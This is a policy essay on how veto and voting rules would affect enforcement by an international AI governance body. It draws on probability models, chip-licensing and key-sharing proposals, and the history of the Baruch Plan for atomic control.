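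The two systems also differ in which mistakes are permanent. A wrongful nuclear launch can't be undone, while a government that delays a valid retaliatory strike by an hour may still be able to order it later. For an AI authority's milder powers, failing to act may be the irreversible mistake, because the authority can lift a sanction but can't recall a model once a prohibited training run has finished. Lifting a sanction doesn't undo all of its harm, though, since a developer that the authority wrongly stopped for six months will have lost that time to its rivals. And destroying a data centre by mistake would be about as permanent as any other military strike.

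Refusing consent can also cause a shutdown. In the nuclear case, a government that withholds the code for a missile only prevents its launch. Under some proposals, however, AI chips would work only while they hold a current licence, so a government that withholds its signature would stop the computing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine a system in which the rules loaded on a chip expire after perhaps three months, and the chip locks down if its owner hasn't installed an update by then. They warn that a state whose signature was essential could use this to "extract excessive concessions from others". The never requirement is supposed to prevent abusive shutdowns, but here a member could cause one by using its veto.

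The same reversal changes which state has the most influence. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every major state must approve a new restriction, the state most tolerant of risk effectively sets the level of safety. If every major state must instead approve continued computing, the level is set by the most cautious state, or by the one most willing to pretend to be cautious in a negotiation.

### Does a strong veto mean weak enforcement?

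The argument that a strong veto makes enforcement weak has five premises:

1. The veto covers whatever action would stop the violation.
2. The defector has a veto, or has an ally that does.
3. Whichever of them has the veto will use it.
4. When it does, the violation continues.
5. Nobody outside the authority can stop the violation.
6. Therefore the defector can break the limits and nobody will stop it.

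The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. How often they are all true depends on the authority's design and on who defects.

The designers decide how much a veto covers. A member that can block only visits to its military sites can't keep inspectors out of a commercial data centre. A shutdown veto covers everything, but a member that uses it to protect one building also loses the monitoring of its rivals. The first premise is most plausible for a general action veto, which a member can use repeatedly while losing little.

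Most states in the draft treaty wouldn't have a veto. A small country that broke the limits would need the United States or China to veto action against it, and both might refuse. But those two countries are the furthest ahead in AI, and the drafters think no agreement would work without both. The second premise is therefore false of most states but true of the ones best able to build a dangerous system. Even if a suspect were barred from voting on its own case, an ally with a veto could still protect it.

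A defector with a veto might hesitate to use it, since refusing an inspection looks suspicious. How suspicious it looks depends on how often innocent members also refuse, which they may do to protect military or commercial secrets. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 suspected members are defectors, and that 9 of them refuse inspection, along with 18 of the 90 innocent members. Only a third of the refusals come from defectors. That might justify closer monitoring, but it would be a weak basis for sanctions and a terrible one for a military strike. The third premise is therefore fairly safe, because a defector can veto an inspection and believably say it is protecting its secrets.

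Whether the violation then continues depends on what happens by default. If a member blocks an inspection, the training run that inspectors would have checked continues. If it refuses to renew a licence that all AI chips need, its own chips stop along with everyone else's. In the second case, the fourth premise is false unless the defector has chips outside the system or has found a way to run chips without the licence.

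States can also act outside the authority. Under the draft treaty, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The United States already restricts chip exports without asking anyone's permission. A common system of export controls might achieve more, but it would depend on its members staying in it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to make such a system robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Another disadvantage of enforcement by individual states is that no other state can veto it. If members block the authority so often that powerful states give up on it and act alone, the vetoes will have shifted enforcement to those states, where the never requirement has the least protection.

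The argument is strong for a major power that has a general action veto, in a system where chips keep running if members disagree. It is much weaker for a small state without a patron, or where chips need members' continuing consent to run.

Even if the argument were sound everywhere, removing the veto wouldn't make enforcement strong, because an authority can act only against violations it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has traced only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, and it looked only at large sites. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller.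 Inspectors would have to find hidden clusters between these two sizes by other means, such as sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before other parts of enforcement as the computing needed for a dangerous system shrinks.

### A model of five states voting

A simple model can illustrate how much a veto reduces reliability. Suppose five states vote on each action the authority proposes. Each state independently approves a justified action with probability 0.95 and an unjustified one with probability 0.30. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

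If each of *n* members approves a proposal with probability *p*, the probability that at least *k* of them approve it is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) used this formula to study how organisations decide which projects to accept, and showed that requiring more approvals always makes a committee accept fewer bad projects and reject more good ones. In nuclear terms, raising *k* makes the never requirement easier to meet and the always requirement harder.

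| Approvals required | Justified action passes | Unjustified action passes | Justified action passes when its target is a member that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 77.4% | 0.24% | 0% |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 3.1% | 81.5% |
| Three of five | 99.9% | 16.3% | 98.6% |

When all five member states must approve an action, each has an action veto. The authority then fails to take nearly a quarter of justified actions, even though each state judges them correctly 95% of the time and no state is cheating. Requiring only four approvals prevents most of these failures. It also lets through about thirteen times as many unjustified actions, although they remain rare.

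Lowering the requirement from five approvals to four raises the probability that a justified action passes by 20.36 percentage points and the probability that an unjustified one passes by 2.835 points, a ratio of about 7.2. The four-approval rule is therefore better as long as the expected harm from wrongful action is less than about 7.2 times the expected harm from missed action. The expected harm from wrongful action is the probability that a proposal is unjustified multiplied by the harm of carrying it out, and the expected harm from missed action is the probability that a proposal is justified multiplied by the harm of failing to act.

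If half of all proposals are justified, the looser rule is better unless a wrongful action does more than 7.2 times as much harm as a missed one. If nine in ten are justified, that figure rises to about 65. The best voting rule therefore depends partly on the quality of the cases the authority's staff bring. Going down to three approvals is worthwhile only if the expected harm from wrongful action is less than about a sixth of the expected harm from missed action. That might be true of a routine inspection, but it is hard to imagine for sabotage.

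A unanimity rule blocks more justified actions as the authority grows. Ten members of the same quality would all approve a justified action only 59.9% of the time, and twenty would do so only 35.8% of the time. The additional members add very little safety, because five members already let through only about one unjustified action in 400. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of a committee, but by less than the number of members added. An authority that began with two members and a consensus rule would have good reason to change the rule as it admitted more.

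Enforcement may also need several approvals in a row. Suppose members vote first on an inspection, then on economic penalties, and then on restricting the violator's chips. If the votes are independent, all three pass 46% of the time under unanimity and 93% of the time when four approvals are enough. This probably exaggerates the difference, since a state that has seen the inspectors' evidence and voted for penalties is likely to support the next step too. But the calculation also leaves out the time each vote takes, and a training run may finish before the third vote.

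These figures hold only if every member votes on the merits. If the target is itself a member and always refuses, no justified action against it can pass under unanimity. If four approvals are enough, justified action passes whenever the other four members agree, which happens 81.5% of the time. The probability of unjustified action against the target also falls, to 0.8%, because all four of the others would have to make the same mistake. In these cases, unanimity is better only if the expected harm from wrongful action is more than about 100 times that from missed action. A veto reduces reliability mostly by letting the target vote, and much less through honest disagreement.

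If the target has one ally that also always refuses, however, the four-of-five rule blocks justified action every time, just as unanimity does. A three-of-five rule would still let it pass 85.7% of the time.

Other assumptions in the model also make voting look more reliable. Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement, which describes managers choosing projects reasonably well but the United States and China poorly. They also treat each member's error rates as fixed, though they note that in practice these may depend on the organisation's structure. A state that knows four others can block a bad proposal might approve it carelessly to please an ally. Under unanimity, each state might use its vote to bargain over something unrelated, and the probability of approving a justified action could then be far below 95%.

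### Shutdown keys

A shutdown veto makes the system less reliable because a state might turn it off without good reason. Suppose each of the five states holds a key and has a 2% chance of misusing it in any given year (the 2% is also invented). If one key is enough to disable the system, a wrongful shutdown happens in 9.6% of years, and the system has only a 36% chance of going a decade without one. If disabling it takes two keys, at least two states misuse theirs in 0.38% of years, which is 25 times less often.

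Cryptographers have known how to build such a rule since 1979, when Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* showed how to split a secret number, such as the code for a safe, into pieces so that any *k* holders can recover it but *k* − 1 of them learn nothing. For two holders out of five, the method works like drawing a straight line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point could lie on a line that crosses the axis at any height, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Requiring three holders means using a curve that three points determine, and so on.

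Shamir thought his scheme suited groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". He wrote that if every member must consent, each member's veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". Choosing *k* and *n* properly lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it. He also noted that a group could give its more important members extra pieces. An authority could give a major power two pieces and every other member one, but the major power could then trigger on its own any shutdown that requires only two pieces.

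If an abuse worries all five members equally, requiring a second key seems to reduce protection against a rogue authority only slightly. If each state would recognise a serious abuse and use its key with probability 0.8 (again an invented figure), at least one state would do so 99.97% of the time and at least two would do so 99.3% of the time. If all five keys were necessary, the figure would drop to 32.8%. But if four members are using the authority to hold back the fifth, only the fifth will want to turn it off. It can do that only if one key is enough, so a government that expects to be outnumbered will probably insist on a key that works alone.

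### Correlated votes

The advantage of the looser rules depends largely on the assumption that states make mistakes independently. In practice, they might all rely on the same intelligence report or the same faulty sensor, and allies often vote together for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If all five states always voted the same way, justified actions would pass 95% of the time and unjustified ones 30% of the time, whether the rule was three of five or unanimity.

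A more realistic case is a bloc of three allies that always vote together, alongside two independent states, which makes three separate decisions instead of five. Under unanimity, justified actions pass 85.7% of the time and unjustified ones 2.7% of the time. If four approvals are enough, the bloc needs only one more vote, and the figures rise to 94.8% and 15.3%. Unjustified action is then five times as likely as it is under the same rule with five independent voters. Switching from unanimity to four approvals is worthwhile only if the expected harm from wrongful action is less than about 0.72 times the expected harm from missed action, compared with 7.2 times when all five voters are independent.

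Shutdown keys have the same weakness. If two of the five key-holders are close allies that would misuse their keys together, the two-key rule fails in about 2.1% of years instead of 0.38%. Shamir similarly observed that when a company's cheques need three signatures, a dishonest executive must find two accomplices. This is a serious obstacle only if accomplices are hard to find.

This gives designers a reason to choose voters and key-holders that don't belong to the same alliance and that collect their own evidence. But states that aren't allied are often rivals, and rivals may be slower to approve even a justified action. If each state's probability of approving a justified action fell from 0.95 to 0.85, such actions would pass 83.5% of the time under the four-of-five rule and only 44.4% under unanimity.

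## What control do current AI proposals give member states?

Under Aarne and Petrie's design, states would agree on rules for AI chips, which the chips would then enforce automatically. A chip could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed agreed safety checks. No member would have an action veto, because there would be no separate decision to enforce the rules. Members would instead decide what the rules are, how they can be changed, how long they last and what the chips do when the rules expire.

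Other proposals leave enforcement to a weighted vote, to national governments or to whoever issues chip licences. Several don't specify who could stop enforcement.

### How chips would receive new rules

Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small second processor, which would check the chip's work against the current rules. Nobody can buy such a device yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international "pause button" on AI development, estimates that it will take several more years of research.

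During assembly, the manufacturer would store in this processor the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs of states. A public key lets the chip check that an approver's signature is genuine, but nobody can use it to forge one. Aarne and Petrie then suggest the following procedure:

1. The approvers negotiate an update to the rules, and all of them sign it. Chips reject an update if any signature is missing.
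2. The update has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which a clock on the chip tracks. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix faults quickly.
3. Before that date, the approvers sign a new update. If they can't agree on one, a majority of them can extend the old one.
4. If they do neither, the chip locks down or falls back to a restrictive set of baseline rules.

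Suppose there are five approvers, and after an accident four of them want to lower the limit on training runs. If the fifth refuses, the four can't lower it, but any three of them can extend the old rules, so every chip keeps working under the old limit. The fifth approver has blocked a new restriction without weakening the existing one. The fifth could also stop the other four from loosening the limit. In both cases, the rules that all five last agreed on stay in force.

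The expiry dates exist because owners might otherwise never install a stricter update. Aarne and Petrie considered instead having owners report which version they were running and face retaliation if they fell behind. But a state could then wait until its rivals had installed a new restriction and, for a while, be the only one still able to do what the restriction prohibited.

### How many states should have to sign

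Requiring every approver's signature helps meet the never requirement by making it hard for a few governments to write rules for their own political ends. A larger and more varied set of approvers makes this harder still. The drawback is that the approver most tolerant of risk sets the level of safety, and a larger set is likely to include a more tolerant one. Negotiations also take longer with more parties, which is a problem because the technology changes quickly. Small states might refuse to join an agreement that gave them no say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could share one signature.

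The main alternative is to let a supermajority change the rules. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only by holding more than *n* − *k* votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, it would need four. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.) If a major state had fewer votes than that, the others could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in that state, or threaten to do so to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, so that any change would in effect need their approval. They also see a case for giving no state that many votes, since a supermajority could then act against any state that was becoming too powerful. Governments might accept this if none of them knew which state that would eventually be.

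The number of signatures needed to extend the old rules is a separate choice. If one signature were enough, no single approver could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. However, an approver could sign a stricter update along with everyone else, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto chips in its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that the stricter update existed. Requiring more signatures makes this cheating harder but makes a shutdown easier to cause. With five approvers, the trade-off is as follows.

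| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals that would let the rules expire | Approvers needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| One | Five | One |
| Two | Four | Two |
| Three | Three | Three |
| Four | Two | Four |
| Five | One | Five |

A majority rule falls in the middle of this range, and it gives less protection when there are fewer approvers. With three, a majority is two, so two approvers could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third gave them what they wanted. Their own chips would stop as well, so the threat is most believable from states that have other chips to use. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want a minority to have this leverage, because the minority could demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

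They also look for technical ways to prevent secret extensions. Chips could report remotely which rules they had loaded, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and so couldn't report. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a secure processor that numbered everything it signed and could not sign two conflicting updates. Nobody has worked out the details of such a processor.

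### A state that the rules no longer bind

An approver might find a way to free its own chips from the rules. It would still be an approver, so it could refuse to sign any repair that would bind it again, or any looser rules that would let the others catch up. If the design had no way to extend old rules, the approver could also let everyone else's chips expire.

A majority extension prevents that shutdown, but the other states remain bound by the old rules while the defector is not. Any veto carries this danger if its holder may be the violator, and the danger is greater here because the honest states have given up the ability to respond in kind. Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility alone could make the whole arrangement unacceptable to important states. This is one reason they expect an agreement based only on verification, which every state can quickly abandon, to be more stable.

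The inability to leave quickly is also one of the design's main attractions. A government that changed its mind under a verification agreement could turn all its chips to prohibited work overnight. Under shared rules, it would first have to make chips without the controls, which would give others time to react. Whether shared rules are better therefore depends heavily on how hard the chips are to tamper with, which nobody can know before the chips exist.

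### Baseline rules and a deliberate veto over research

The harm from a deadlock depends partly on what an expired chip can still do. It could fall back to baseline rules that allowed any computation in a small cluster with slow network connections, rather than lock down completely. It could also continue work the authorities had once approved, such as running a finished model they had confirmed was safe. Aarne and Petrie compare such rules to a bill of rights, because no later majority could remove these uses.

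If the baseline covered most uses outside research, letting the rules expire would be much less disastrous, and the approvers might not need the power to extend them. States might also accept supermajority voting more readily, since a state that disliked a new rule could fall back to the baseline. But a major state would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. Baseline rules would also be very hard to build into the first generations of these chips.

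Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite approach, in which any approver can stop AI research by withholding its signature. The argument is that advanced AI could affect everyone, and might threaten humanity's existence, so developers should need the continuing consent of all the major powers. This approach would be easier to accept if research chips were separate from the chips that run finished systems, because a refusal would then halt research and leave critical services working.

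A government that depends on the shared system has a reason not to veto renewal, since refusing consent would stop its own research chips too. But a government that had secretly escaped the system might want to halt everyone else's research.

Another way to reassure states is to allow the rules only to become looser. The first version might ban all large computing jobs, and later versions would add exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. Chip owners would then not need to fear that an update would impose an abusive rule. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet and think it might suit the period after a major accident, when governments agree that the danger is real but not on how large it is. However, if the original rules had a gap, nobody could force owners to install a fix. Computing jobs small enough for the original rules to allow could also become dangerous as training methods improved.

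### Licences that any major state can issue

Rules apply to every chip, but a licence lets an authority make decisions about a particular user. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing work. When the chip has done that much, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. Whoever issues the licences can therefore stop one company or data centre without affecting any others.

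If only one government issued the licences that chips need to run, it could refuse them to its critics or competitors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling a user would require all of them to refuse. If the United States, China and the European Union were the issuers, for example, the United States could not shut down a German company for commercial reasons, because the company could get its licence from the European Union.

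This protects users from abusive shutdowns about as well as any shared system could. It also recreates the unanimity rule, because a shutdown needs the agreement of every issuer, including the target state. China could keep a prohibited project running in its own territory by signing the project's licences, whatever the other issuers had found.

A compromise would be to require each user to hold licences from two issuers. With five issuers, four refusals would be enough to disable a user, and a state that wanted to protect a violator would need another issuer's help.

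Aarne and Petrie also see licensing as a check on governments that might hide chips by claiming to have lost them. If other states could verify that nobody was licensing the missing chips, they could be more confident that the chips weren't in a secret data centre. This works only if the government that reported the loss can't issue the licences itself, so it would fail if one signature were enough to issue a licence.

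They also describe a more limited power, in which a chip could lock itself unless it was close enough to an approved server, as measured by how quickly the two exchanged messages. The server's owner could control where chips operate, but couldn't choose a particular chip to lock.

### Forethought's shared AI project

The research organisation Forethought has proposed a different kind of body, in which member states would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Members would agree not to train any system with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved and oversaw the training. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to the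 project's AI. Those that broke the limit would be excluded from all AI-related trade.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip production. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Other countries would influence only a few important decisions, which Forethought argues would secure most of the benefits of an international project without much of the bureaucracy. In terms of the always/never dilemma, the American majority helps to ensure that the project can act, and it restrains every country except the United States. Forethought also proposes the majority because it doubts that the United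 States would join on other terms.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include deploying a model, deciding whether an outside country has kept to the limits, and enforcing the project's agreements. The other members would have at most 48%, so the United States could veto enforcement, including enforcement against itself. With the other eight founding members, which would hold 15% between them, the United States would have 67%, just over two-thirds. It would therefore need almost all of these eight to pass a major decision, unless it had support from countries that joined later.

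That restraint on the United States could fail, because companies could buy shares from the 23% set aside for later investors but would get no votes. If companies bought all of those shares, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. Forethought's summary prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but its draft treaty leaves out that condition. A government that joined to restrain the United States would need to get the condition back into the text.

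The second condition would help violators as well as the allies. An outside country that broke the limits could escape the trade penalties if any four of the nine founding members, or the United States alone, blocked enforcement.

### Shutdown switches and locked models

Forethought's other safeguards are physical and cryptographic. The project would place half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project has built artificial general intelligence. The switches therefore serve the never requirement and are meant mainly to restrain the United States.

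The switches would also let the allies enforce the agreement against the United States without any American votes. In most designs a veto obstructs enforcement, but here the allies could use theirs to enforce the agreement by switching off the project's machines if the United States defected. Pressing the switch would not stop a violator outside the project, and it may help one, because a rival could keep training while the project's machines were off.

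If each leader could act alone, each would have a shutdown veto, and mistakes would become more common. At the earlier example's invented misuse rate of 2% per key per year, nine keys would produce a wrongful shutdown in about one year in six. The switches would also have to keep working in buildings in the United States after an American government had decided to disconnect them.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes, in a footnote to the newsletter version, that the United States might not accept such switches. It offers a milder version, in which each founding member owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own share if it thinks others have broken the agreement. Because the chips are expensive, a government would be unlikely to destroy them on a whim. But a member that owned a twentieth of the chips could remove only a twentieth of the computing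 power, and an American government that had seized the rest could carry on.

The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Each of the nine founding members would hold a piece of the key, perhaps split using Shamir's secret sharing, and any six could unlock the model together. This threshold is a compromise between the two requirements, because it prevents a smaller group from using the model but still allows a legitimate use when up to three members are unreachable or obstructive.

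Like the switches, the lock is meant to restrain the United States. But if members held equal pieces of the key, any six US allies could unlock the model without the United States. The voting rules would forbid them to deploy the model, but the cryptography wouldn't stop them. The lock also protects the weights only while they are encrypted. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controlled the data centre at that moment might be able to copy the weights, unless the chips prevented it.

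China would have none of these powers. Forethought would encourage it to join, but left it out of the founding group because it assumed the United States would refuse to include it. China could buy shares, but even all 23% would be too few to block a major decision, and it would have no switch and no piece of the key. If the Chinese government feared misuse of the project, it would have to depend on Canada or Germany to press the switch.

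Forethought published the design as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to pursue, and the author expects many of the details to be wrong. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks AI systems' improvements to their own software may have a smaller effect than he expected.

### Proposals that leave the decision rule open

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would include the United States and China and apply to civilian and military AI. Developers would have to submit models above a computing threshold to government AI safety institutes for testing. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

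The recommendations don't specify what would happen if the institutes disagreed, and they include no rule for deciding whether to act against a government that failed to order a pause. Since each state is ultimately responsible for enforcement, the developer's own government could prevent a pause by doing nothing. It might also be the one that judged whether the model was dangerous, despite having the most to lose from a pause. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may only be able to run the most revealing tests on models from its own country, because those tests need deep access to a model and sometimes security clearance.

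Proposals for controlling chips tend to explain how chips would be locked in more detail than how the decision to lock them would be made. Under the "pause button" plan, a central authority would ordinarily renew chip licences automatically, but would refuse renewal if, for example, a chip had moved to a prohibited country. The authority might be a national regulator, which can protect its own country's companies, or a treaty body, which has to settle disagreements among its members. The plan's account of licensing includes no voting rule for settling them, and the plan mentions joint authorisation by several parties only for unlocking trained models.

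*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states that produce advanced chips form a Secure Chips Agreement. Their chips could contain a processor that needs a continuing signed certificate from a "counterparty", who would stop sending it if the chips were diverted. The producing states would jointly decide how to revise these features. The arrangement would mainly control buyers and smugglers. A country that bought the chips could lose the use of them but would have no similar power over the producers.

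*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) focuses on making the lock hard to defeat by spreading thousands of small security circuits throughout each chip. It mentions approval by several independent parties as a possible later extension. The number of approvals required would determine whether one state could stop a chip alone or would need help from the others. That number might be hard to change once the design was in hardware, because new chips take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones.

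| Proposal | What someone decides | Whose agreement it takes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie, rules | Whether to change the limits | Every approver | The old limits continue if a majority extends them |
| Aarne and Petrie, licences | Whether to disable a user | Every issuing state | The user's chips keep working |
| Forethought | Whether to enforce the agreement | Two-thirds of votes and, in the summary, six of nine founders | No enforcement |
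| Scholefield and colleagues | Whether to pause a model | Institutes judge the risk and states carry out the pause | Unstated |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Whether to renew a chip licence | A regulator or treaty body, with no voting rule for the latter | The chip shuts down or slows |

If a proposal has no decision rule, control is likely to fall to whoever holds the signing keys or governs the territory where the chips are. Most of the world's governments would neither hold the keys nor have the chips on their territory.

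Small wording changes can also transfer this control. *Article III* of a draft treaty from September 2025 would let the governing council extend an emergency limit beyond thirty days by majority vote if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead gave every council member the renewal veto already described.

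## How have earlier treaties limited the veto over enforcement?

Governments argued over the great powers' veto when they wrote the UN Charter in 1945, and again in 1946, when they tried to put atomic energy under international control and disagreed about whether a violator could veto its own punishment. They never settled the question. Later treaties have mostly left the great powers' veto in place, but some let an inspection, a sanction or a ruling go ahead unless enough governments act to stop it.

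### What the Baruch Plan proposed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international body to control atomic energy. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the body would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would also control the world's uranium and thorium and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

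This monopoly would have made violations easy to recognise. Only the atomic authority could have run a dangerous plant, so any such plant run by anyone else would have broken the rules, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there. An AI authority that left data centres with their owners would have a harder job, because it would have to find out what each owner was doing with its chips.

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the atomic authority's plants or obstructing its work. The UN Security Council would decide how to respond, but its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) each had a veto. Baruch proposed removing the veto for atomic violations only, mainly because he thought the response could not wait for debate. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might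 need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, and less if it had prepared in secret.

Only a year earlier, the United States had helped write the veto into the UN Charter. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress by Wu (1972), American experts had looked for a voting rule that could override a single permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let an international body order American forces into action without US consent. Wu attributes the change of policy partly to the destructive power of the bomb and partly to growing distrust of the Soviet Union. American officials thought the most likely violator was the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and Moscow was already using its veto often.

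The United States would also have kept a kind of veto. Control was to begin in stages, and the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the process was to start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little. If the United States disliked what the survey found, it could abandon the plan and keep the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both first.

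### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal report left out punishment

Baruch took most of his plan from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which a board of consultants had written for the State Department three months earlier. David Lilienthal chaired the board, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist, and a committee under Dean Acheson supervised it. The board offered its proposals as "a place to begin" and acknowledged that it had left many questions untouched. The report did not address punishment, and it also avoided the veto, as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* notes.

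Historians give different reasons for the omission. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* attributes it to a wish to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu reports that James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, told the consultants at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on them.

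The board had an idea of what would follow a violation. While drafting the report, one board member imagined that the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sent soldiers to seize a plant. He would need about a year to make a bomb. In that time, the other member countries would notice that their inspectors had disappeared and go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first. In this scenario, the atomic authority provides a warning, and each government decides for itself how to respond, without a vote.

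Baruch's team thought a warning was far too little. When they met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. Everyone from the two groups opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. Baruch believed that the warning might be as short as three months and that new technology could shorten it further. The disagreement therefore depended partly on a technical estimate of how long the warning would be. States with a year to react may not need a voting rule that guarantees a quick decision, but a long argument in the Security Council could use up most of a three-month warning.

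### The Soviet objections and the December vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered that states should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and arrange controls afterwards. He rejected any change to the veto, which he said "should be retained in any circumstances", according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946).

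Gromyko accepted that violators could be punished. His first proposal left it to each state to punish them under its own laws, but the newspaper report *Atomic Energy* records that on 31 July he told a committee the Security Council could also impose sanctions. In February 1947 he agreed that violators "should not be left unpunished", as another delegate reminded him in a United Nations debate by quoting those words. But under the Soviet proposal, any one of the five permanent members could block the punishment.

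The Soviet Union had two main objections to the American plan. One was that the great powers had founded the Security Council on the principle that they would act together or not at all. The other was the plan's timing. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the plan one-sided because it put off a ban on the bomb indefinitely, until a broad system of control was in place. In the meantime, the United States would be the only country with atomic weapons.

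The Soviet Union also had little reason to regard majority voting as neutral, even if it intended to obey the treaty. Most UN members at the time were closer to the United States, so it could expect to lose most votes. In December 1945 it had agreed to the creation of the Atomic Energy Commission only on condition that the commission answered to the Security Council on security matters. There, according to the Department of Energy history, the Soviet Union could veto any step it disliked.

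The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the other delegations had tried to soften the clause on punishment by removing the word "veto" while keeping the clause's effect. Gromyko replied that he objected to the substance, though he accepted that control and inspection bodies could take decisions "by majority in appropriate cases". The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much the members agreed on, but then dropped it.

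The vote settled little, because the commission could only make recommendations. Its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that the report proposed to restrict. The council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. Members suspended the talks in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Did the dispute over the veto cause the failure?

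There is some evidence that the dispute over the veto hurt the Baruch Plan's chances. Kihss described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left in December 1946. Wu also discusses Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, who thought that Baruch may have missed a chance to find out what Gromyko meant by "appropriate cases" by refusing anything less than his original proposal. Talks about the inspectors' powers would have been much less sensitive than talks about the veto. In Bechhoefer's view, Baruch's position also let the Soviet Union reject the plan over a general political principle without discussing how control would work.

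The evidence about Stalin's intentions is stronger. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, prepared the Soviet proposals carefully. In November 1946, when the Americans complained that these proposals included no international control, Molotov suggested adding a permanent system of inspection, and Stalin agreed. The files don't show that either man expected or wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

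Gromyko's remark was recalled long afterwards, but it fits what another Soviet diplomat said at the time. In October 1946 A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

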